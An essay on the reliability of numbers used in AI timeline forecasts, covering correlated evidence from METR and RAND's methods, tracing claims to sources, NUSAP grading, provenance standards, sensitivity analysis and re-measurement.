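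The measured concentration also depends on what counts as a record. METR has 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 of its records. Both horizons for a system come from the same fitted curve, so they are hardly separate results. If each system counted once, METR's share would fall to 26 of 45, or 58%, and the index would rise to about 2.9. The evidence would still be concentrated, but less than in the headline figure.

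Costa also classifies 54 of the audit's 71 records, or 76.1%, as "laboratory releases". At least 35 of those 54 must be from METR, which doesn't develop AI systems, because only 19 of the 71 records came from anywhere else. Someone who sees the percentage repeated without this detail could easily think it refers to AI companies evaluating their own models.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and its 62 systems are not a complete list. Costa chose many of them because they had the records he needed for his original forecast, which may have increased METR's share. He says his percentages describe this sample, not all AI research. He also says the concentration is no criticism of METR, whose openness about its own limitations made the audit possible. But no other group has measured the same abilities over the same years, so nobody can estimate how much METR's methods bias its results.

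### RAND's three methods

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues present agreement between forecasts as one of their main findings. They write that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". They rate the shift "High" for robustness in a table of signals, and define robustness in a note as consistency and independence.

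The changes are large:

- In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
- Cotra's model gave about 2050 in 2020, while later analyses of such models with updated trends give about 2030.

Using different methods doesn't guarantee independent errors. A survey collects researchers' opinions, Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part, and a compute model multiplies growth rates. But survey respondents and Metaculus users can read the compute forecasts, and the people who build compute models can look up Metaculus. In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to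 correlated errors". They also describe compute-centric forecasting as a young field "with few independent models and modelers". If the correlation r between the methods' errors is 0.5, three methods provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones.

The methods also agree only on the direction, and their dates still range from about 2030 to 2047, partly because they define the target differently. Suppose, as in the cascade example, that each method is right about the direction two-thirds of the time. If three methods agree, the odds that they are right about it would be 8 to 1 if they were independent, but only 2 to 1 if they all reacted to the same information.

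The forecasters probably reacted to much of the same information, since AI systems improved faster than most people had expected. One survey came before ChatGPT's release and the other after it, and Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly after a major new model. Updating a forecast for this reason is sensible and isn't herding, but the three shifts mostly reflect one development, the recent speed of progress. They aren't independent evidence that progress at this speed will lead to AGI, because the forecasts share that assumption.

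Sarma and colleagues are more careful about investment, warning that companies' forecasts and investments may "reinforce each other rather than serve as independent confirmation" because the firms that spend the most also tend to predict the earliest dates. Yet in their table they rate capital investment "High" on the same scale of consistency and independence.

They also cite "an independent European policy assessment reviewing the same evidence", which concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published that assessment too. A second group reviewing the same evidence may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't show that the evidence is right.

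The report rates specific dates "Low" and tells decision-makers to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of a particular year. That advice would be sound even if one person had made all the forecasts. But the claim that agreement strengthens the signal is weaker than the "High" rating suggests, because the report doesn't estimate how closely the methods' errors are related.

### Counting a shared number once

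A forecaster could reasonably defend relying on the same sources as other forecasters. METR has the longest record of how AI agents handle long tasks, and Epoch AI has the largest public collection of compute estimates. It would be silly to replace their data with private guesses just to be different.

A single forecaster does better by using the shared growth rate. In the earlier example, a forecast with that rate had a standard error of 7.1 years. With a private guess that was twice as uncertain, the standard error would rise to √(100 + 25), or 11.2 years. A group of ten forecasters, however, could do better with private guesses. If the errors in those guesses were unrelated, the average of the ten forecasts would have a standard error of 3.5 years, compared with 5.2 if everyone used the shared rate. As in a cascade, a choice that is sensible for each person can make the group less accurate.

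The advantage of combining several guesses depends on their being independent, which they seldom are. Most people who guess at the rate of algorithmic progress have already seen "3x a year". If ten guesses all started from that published number, each would include its error as well as their own.

Forecasters can sensibly share the best measurement, provided that whoever combines their forecasts counts it once. This means giving the shared input one range of uncertainty and moving all the forecasts together when it changes. For example, Surfshark's average of 2.07 Wh for a ChatGPT query included de Vries's estimate twice. Counting that estimate once would have lowered the average to about 1.6 Wh.

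Counting a source once prevents false confidence, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. A second measurement of the growth rate, as good as the first and with unrelated errors, would help the ten forecasters in the example most. If they all used the average of the two measurements, the standard error of their combined forecast would fall from 5.2 years to 3.9. Adding twenty more forecasts that used the first measurement would instead reduce it only to 5.1.

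## Tracing, grading and re-measuring a number

A second measurement of a shared input can improve many forecasts at once, but it costs money. Tracing the number costs much less and should come first, because the original source may contain a better value than the copies, or may describe something else. A reader can then grade the number and decide whether a new measurement would change the forecast enough to justify the cost.

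### Tracing a claim to its source

The first step in tracing a number is to write out the claim with its unit, date and scope. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Biological Anchors, for example, Scott Alexander writes that AI "actually got 10.7x better every year". The quantity is effective compute, the unit is a growth factor per year, and the scope is the largest training runs. The dates are less clear, because Alexander took the figure from John Crox's report card, and he explains that Crox's numbers, from Epoch AI, combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections of what AI companies plan to do next. His past-tense sentence may therefore include growth that hasn't happened yet.

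Then open each document that the previous one cites and look for the same quantity, not just the same digits. At every step, note whether somebody measured the value, inferred it from other quantities, assumed it or miscopied it. For the algorithmic part of the 10.7x, the trace looks like this:

| Document | What it contains | What happened at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's retrospective (2026) | AI became 10.7x better every year | Miscopied, though mildly: an estimate of effective compute became an observed fact about AI |
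| Crox's report card (2025) | 3.6x from physical compute, 3.0x from algorithms | Inferred by multiplying the two |
| Epoch AI's trend figure | 3.0x from algorithms | Copied from Ho and colleagues with some rounding |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Halving time of about 8 months, or 2.8x a year | Inferred by fitting a formula |
| Published results for about 231 models | Each model's error, size and training data | Mostly measured |

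The chain splits at Crox's report card because the 3.6x is the product of growth in spending, cheaper computing and longer training runs. Each of these needs to be traced separately.

A reader can catch some mistakes without opening another document. Multiplying 3.6 by 3.0 gives 10.8, so a stated product of 10.7 probably means somebody multiplied first and rounded later. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe two tools researchers use for such checks. The GRIM test flags averages that are impossible for the number of people in a study. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. Statcheck recalculates a common measure of statistical significance from the other figures in a paper. When researchers ran it on about 250,000 such values from psychology papers, they found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

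A trace ends when it reaches a document that explains how somebody obtained the number, or when it can go no further. In the second case the number is unverified, but it may still be correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to trace numbers in AI agents' papers, and it could certify only about a quarter of them. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they checked, but they also found support for most of the numbers the program had failed to certify.

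### Grading a number with NUSAP

Nobody will print a whole trace beside every number, so readers need a shorter guide to its quality. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) proposed a notation with five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) explains that the notation is needed because the people who make a measurement usually know how far to trust it, but outsiders presume that the number is good.

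Spread describes how much the value could vary, and assessment is a grade for how reliable it is. The two are independent. Costanza and colleagues compare them to the precision and accuracy of a marksman, who may have faulty sights and put every shot close together in the wrong place. The grade comes from the pedigree, a set of scores from 0 to 4 for how people produced the number:

| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance |
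|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Controlled experiments or statistically valid samples | Total |
| 3 | Theoretical model | Historical or field data | High |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data, indirect measurements | Medium |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low |
| 0 | Definitions or assertions | Pure guesses | None |

The grade is the sum of the three scores divided by 12. Their example is a 1980s prediction that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over 40 years. They scored it 2 in every column, which gives a grade of 0.5, and wrote it as 3 °C ±50% [0.5].

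For GPT-4's training compute, the full notation might be

2 × 10^25 FLOP, F 1000, [0.6], {3, 1, 3}

The numeral is 2 instead of Epoch AI's 2.1 because the spread is too wide to justify a second digit. F 1000 means the highest plausible value is about 1,000 times the lowest. Epoch AI's "Speculative" label allows a factor of 31 in each direction, so the full range is a factor of 31 × 31, or 961. Writing F 31 would make the range far too narrow. The theory scores 3 because the arithmetic of chips, speed and time is well understood. The data score 1 because they come from a leak with unnamed sources. Acceptance scores 3 because forecasters use the figure widely.

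The resulting grade of 0.6 is higher than the climate prediction's, and that ranking is hard to defend. The problem is the acceptance column, which Costanza and colleagues included because a good result should have survived peer review and won over other experts. But nobody outside OpenAI could review the evidence for the GPT-4 figure, and people may accept it only because they have seen it so often. Evidence by citation can therefore raise a number's grade when the notation is used this way.

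*Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, uses a more suitable set of four criteria: proxy, empirical basis, method and validation. Proxy is how closely what was measured matches what people wanted to know. Validation is whether anyone has compared the value with independent measurements. The next table scores three numbers from AI forecasting on these criteria. The scores are illustrative, and another reader might choose different ones.

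| Number | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Average, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.56 |
| GATE's 10^36.5 FLOP to automate all tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

Averaging the scores puts the numbers in a sensible order, but GPT-4's 0.56 still seems too high for a leak. A sound method can't make up for bad data, yet in an average a high score for method offsets a low score for data. It's better to print all four scores and pay most attention to the lowest.

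Costanza and colleagues grade calculations by a similar principle. When a forecaster multiplies several numbers, the product gets the grade of the worst one. Effective compute is a product, so its grade can't be better than that of the rate of algorithmic progress, however carefully Epoch AI counts chips.

Subtraction can increase relative uncertainty even more. If 95 and 92 are each uncertain by 1, their difference is 3 ± 2, so an uncertainty of about 1% becomes 67%. Under the rules of Costanza and colleagues, a difference loses half its grade when it is less than twice the spread. AI Futures subtracts in this way when it uses uplift minus 1 to forecast an Automated Coder. METR's returning developers had an uplift of about 1.2, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.61, so the part that AI adds is about 0.2, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.61.

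The same rules raise a grade by up to half when two independent procedures give nearly the same answer. The two calculations of GPT-4's compute would not qualify as independent, because the leaked utilisation figure connects them.

Assumptions need other criteria, since there is nothing to compare them with. Van der Sluijs and colleagues asked experts whether most of their peers would make the same assumption, how many alternatives were available, and whether the analyst would have chosen differently with more time or money. They didn't ask the experts to reach a consensus, because they considered disagreement part of the uncertainty. GATE's exponent of 4 for the cost of expanding chip production would score badly on the question about alternatives, since the reasoning given for it supports any value above 2.

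### Provenance that a computer can read

If forecasters recorded provenance in a standard format, software could do much of the tracing. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has one called PROV. Under *PROV-DM*, a record covers the people and organisations behind a piece of data, and the material and steps that went into it. According to Dublin Core, the standard dates from April 2013 and is meant for any field, from genomics to journalism.

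In a PROV record, "3x a year" would be an entity derived from another entity, "a halving time of about 8 months". The two activities connecting them are converting the halving time to a yearly rate, 2^(12/8) or 2.83, and rounding that rate to 3. Each activity has an agent, the person or group responsible for it. The PROV data model (Belhajjame, B’Far and colleagues, 2013) also lets users record where a provenance record itself came from, so a reader can find out who claims that the 3x came from Ho and colleagues.

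With such records, a program could list every forecast that uses Ho and colleagues' estimate, showing how many seemingly separate forecasts share it and which ones need new dates if it changes. Costa built a similar graph for his audit, with 269 nodes and 408 labelled connections between models, results, tests and sources. He warns that a graph can reveal missing data or dependence on one source but can't fix either. Even a complete PROV record doesn't make a number reliable, because the number it documents may be a wild guess.

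Zhao's November 2026 paper on time horizons shows what an author can do without adopting a whole standard. An appendix sorts the paper's numbers into four kinds:

- results that a script prints from saved files
- sums and counts derived from those results
- settings from the analysis code
- values quoted from other work

Zhao writes that a table published with the code maps each number to its source field and rounding rule. The rule for intervals is to round outward, so that rounding never makes a result look more certain than it is. For example, 0.172 to 0.703 would become 0.17 to 0.71. The code prints a digital fingerprint of each data file, which would change if anybody edited the file.

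According to Zhao, AI assistants wrote much of the paper's code, so being able to trace each number to its source is especially useful there. For values quoted from other work, however, the trace ends at the cited paper, and the reader has to start a new one from there.

### Choosing which number to check

The best numbers to check have weak support and a large effect on the result. Van der Sluijs and colleagues plot every input on a diagram, with the strength of its support on one axis and its effect on the result on the other. A weakly supported input that hardly affects the result can wait. An influential input with strong support can also wait, because its remaining uncertainty probably reflects real variation that more research won't remove.

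They tried this on the official calculation of how much solvent vapour escapes from paint in the Netherlands. The calculation has 14 inputs and put the 1998 total at 52,000 tonnes, give or take 15%. National sales figures scored 0.7 to 0.8 for strength, so a better survey of Dutch paint sales would have improved an input that was already good. The most troublesome input was the assumed solvent content of imported paint, which scored only 0.3 and had a large effect on the total.

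The same comparison works for the formula for forecast dates. Suppose the target is a trillion times today's effective compute, and that compute grows 4x a year. The date is then 19.9 years away. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Uncertainty | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of today's largest run | A factor of 3 either way | 19.1 to 20.7 |
| Compute that the target requires | A factor of 100 either way | 16.6 to 23.3 |
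| Growth per year | 3x to 10x | 12 to 25.2 |

A hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date by 3.3 years in either direction. The growth rate is uncertain by a much smaller factor, but that uncertainty spreads the date over 13 years. If a new study narrowed the growth rate to between 4x and 6x, the estimate would fall between 15.4 and 19.9 years.

This ranking changes when the target is close. If the target needs only 1,000 times today's effective compute, growth of 3x to 10x a year puts it 3 to 6.3 years away. An error of a factor of 100 in that requirement moves the date by 3.3 years either way, giving a wider range of 1.7 to 8.3 years, so the requirement is the better number to check. Forecasters should therefore do this calculation for each target instead of assuming that growth rates always matter most.

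Cotra admitted that she had spent little time on algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who approved of her openness but objected that "she spent time on the wrong things". Even a rough version of the table above, made in 2020, would have suggested spending more of her time on the growth rate.

Sensitivity also depends on how far the analyst moves each input. Van der Sluijs and colleagues tested a model of world energy use with about 300 variables by varying them between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values. That is a fair first test when nobody knows the real ranges. But if someone did the same with the compute requirement in the date formula, the date would move by half a year at most, although the real uncertainty covers several powers of ten. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also warn that a poorly understood input may be poorly represented in the model,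 in which case the model can't show how much that input matters.

One of the three inputs flagged in the energy model was the rate at which energy efficiency improves on its own. Its role is similar to that of algorithmic progress in an AI forecast.

### Ways to measure again

The available methods find different kinds of error, so the right one depends on what might be wrong.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
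|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of published data | Mistakes in fitting, rounding or stated uncertainty | Faults in the data | Researchers' time |
| Rerunning experiments | Results that depend on one team's set-up | Effects at scales nobody can afford to repeat | Computing power |
| Metering by the developer | Errors in outside estimates | Anything the developer leaves out | Low for the developer, but outsiders can't do it |
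| Blind analysis | Adjustment towards an expected answer | Faults in the data or equipment | A second person and some discipline |
| Old and new tests on the same systems | A change of scale between versions | Faults that both versions share | Extra test runs and access to older models |

Reanalysis is usually the place to start because the data already exist. Reanalysis alone showed that the Chinchilla constants didn't fit DeepMind's own results. But two analyses of published data may rely on some of the same records. Zhao used METR's public records for both versions of its test suite, which contain about 41,600 and 24,000 attempts by AI models. The two sets share 155 tasks and 1,707 attempts, so a result that appears in both has not been independently tested twice.

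Rerunning an experiment produces new data and lets the researcher change one thing at a time, as Hernandez and Brown did when they retrained old image classifiers. This is practical only for models much smaller than the ones in forecasts. For the largest models, the best measurements come from the developer's meters. When Google published the energy use of a typical Gemini prompt, it also explained its method, so outsiders can see what the figure covers even though they can't repeat the measurement.

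Blind analysis takes little effort and would suit growth rates well. When Fairbank's physicists hid a random number in their data, they could no longer steer towards the charge they expected. A forecaster could similarly ask a colleague to pick a secret factor, say 1.5, and multiply each model's training compute by it once for each year after 2020. If compute grew 4x a year, the altered data would show 6x growth.

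The forecaster decides which models to exclude and what curve to fit without knowing whether 6x is high or low. The colleague reveals the factor only after those decisions, and the forecaster divides by it to get the real rate. The colleague also has to remove the models' names, since many forecasters know GPT-3's compute by heart. The method wouldn't catch a false figure in the database, just as blinding wouldn't have corrected Millikan's value for the viscosity of air.

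Some AI researchers already use parts of this approach. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the rules of their tracing program before anyone labelled a number, and their annotators didn't see its verdicts. They also tested the program on papers they hadn't used to develop it, and the annotators agreed with 27 of its 29 certifications.

### Linking two versions of a test

When a research group replaces a test, forecasters need to know how the old scores relate to the new ones. The direct way to find out is to run both versions on the same systems. Costa found seven systems with time horizons from both of METR's suites and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

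log2(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log2(old horizon)

If the slope were 1, every new horizon would be the same multiple of the old one, and the growth rate would stay the same. With a slope of 1.206, a model whose old horizon is 10 times as long as another's has a new horizon 16 times as long as the other's (10^1.206). The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, which gives a range of 10.5 to 24.5 times.

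A steeper scale also shortens the doubling time. For models released since 2024, METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days. Dividing this by 1.206 gives 90 days, and METR's fit to the new suite gave 89. Almost all of the apparent acceleration between the two suites could therefore come from the change of scale. The two calculations rely on many of the same results, so their close match isn't independent evidence, and it can't show which suite has the better scale.

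Seven systems are too few to estimate the link precisely. According to Costa, a departure from a slope of 1 would have to be about 25% for a sample like this to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a departure of 10% would take about 31 systems, more than the 26 with METR horizons in his audit. That estimate assumes the new systems would be as noisy and as closely bunched as the seven. METR might need fewer if it deliberately chose systems from across the full range of scores.

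His calculation also leaves out the errors in the old horizons. Such errors usually make a fitted slope too shallow, so the real difference between the suites could be larger.

Whether an analyst compares raw or transformed scores can matter as much as the number of systems. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope was 1.31 with raw percentages, 1.98 with their logarithms, and 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds, which is better suited to scores capped at 100%. Someone could use the same six models to argue that the scale had barely changed or that it had almost doubled. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options, so no formula can fully convert one score into the other.

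Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a test changes. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so it will still be available for the next version of the test, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

### Six things a forecast should report

A reader can check a forecast much more easily if the forecaster records the necessary details at the start. Costa lists six things that a defensible forecast should report:

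1. What exactly it predicts, and for which group of systems or tasks.
2. Which test and version it uses, how the questions have changed, and how scores from different versions relate.
3. Which model it covers, with its tools, its computing budget during the test and the person or program that graded it.
4. Which systems have data on both the input and the outcome, and how the forecaster dealt with missing values.
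5. Where the numbers came from, which sources depend on each other, and whether anyone has replicated them independently.
6. How the forecaster will test the method on past data, under rules fixed in advance.

The list is hard to satisfy, and Costa's planned forecast failed because data was missing. But he doesn't want forecasters to wait for perfect measurements. Someone extrapolating from release dates, for instance, can leave out compute figures if they say so.

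The extrapolation that reaches a one-month time horizon in March 2027 could easily include its target, a 50% success rate on METR's kind of tasks, and its test, Time Horizon 1.1, but there would be no independent replication to list. That gap would tell readers to treat the date cautiously, even if they didn't understand how METR fits its curves.

### The case for rough numbers

If people had to trace, grade and re-measure every number, many would stop using numbers and rely on intuition, which could be worse. Alexander made this argument in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013). A guess that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month may be wrong by a factor of four, but it still conveys that a breakdown is unlikely.

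His best example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is then

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Most doctors guess about 80%. Suppose a doctor can't remember how common the disease is and guesses 3% instead of 1%. The formula then gives 20%, which is wrong but much closer than 80%. Even a guess of 10% gives 48%. Calculating with a bad input can be more accurate than not calculating at all, because people are worse at combining the numbers by intuition than at guessing each one.

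In the comments on Slate Star Codex, one reader argued that anyone who makes up a number should also test how the conclusion changes with it, since a tiny change in the number can change a decision between two nearly equal options. Another replied that requiring this would discourage people from using numbers at all. A third suggested an easier test, making up the numbers more than once and distrusting the answer if it changes a lot.

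The other objection was that numbers can convey false precision. A listener who hears "0.05" may assume it came from a technical manual, while "a fairly small chance" makes clear that the speaker is guessing. Alexander agreed that people need to label made-up numbers clearly.

That condition is hard to meet once other people cite the number. A reader who finds the doctor's 3% in someone else's report probably won't know that she guessed it, because citation chains tend to lose that kind of label. His argument is strong for a person who makes up a number to help with their own decision, but it gets weaker each time somebody passes the number on.

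Biological Anchors also supports Alexander's side. Rough numbers are worth publishing when readers can see that they are rough and can change them. Cotra wrote down a rate of algorithmic progress that she knew was rough, so Crox could later replace it and see how far the forecast date moved. If she had written only that transformative AI would probably arrive around the middle of the century, nobody could have found the mistake.

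### Secrecy, rewards and moving targets

Secrecy stops many traces early. The trace for GPT-4 ends with unnamed sources, and reanalysis can't take it further. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace AI agents' numbers only because the benchmark's creators had released every file from every run, which human researchers rarely do. Costa adds that AI companies may have much better private records, but outsiders can't use them to check a forecast.

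When a value is unavailable, leaving it out is better than filling the gap with an average. Costanza and colleagues give the example of a Louisiana wetlands study in which the table of economic values has question marks for the benefits nobody had estimated. A zero would have made the total look complete. In AI data, an average would be misleading because the figures are not missing at random.

Checking numbers also takes work that brings little credit. Van der Sluijs and colleagues needed a workshop of 19 experts to grade 39 inputs to the energy model. They also found that testing an assumption in a long chain of calculations often meant building a new model. Someone who confirms a number has nothing new to announce, and forecasters who use the number benefit from the check whether or not they helped pay for it. Funders could set aside part of their forecasting money for checking the one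 or two inputs that most affect the forecast date.

Finally, some quantities change faster than anyone can check them. If time horizons double every 89 days, a careful study that takes six months will describe models with horizons about a quarter as long as those of the newest models. The study can still show whether the method works, and its result remains a good data point if it is labeled with the date and model. Other quantities are fixed, such as those for the original GPT-4's training run, which is over. If OpenAI released the figure ten years from now, it would still replace an estimate that trend lines depend on.
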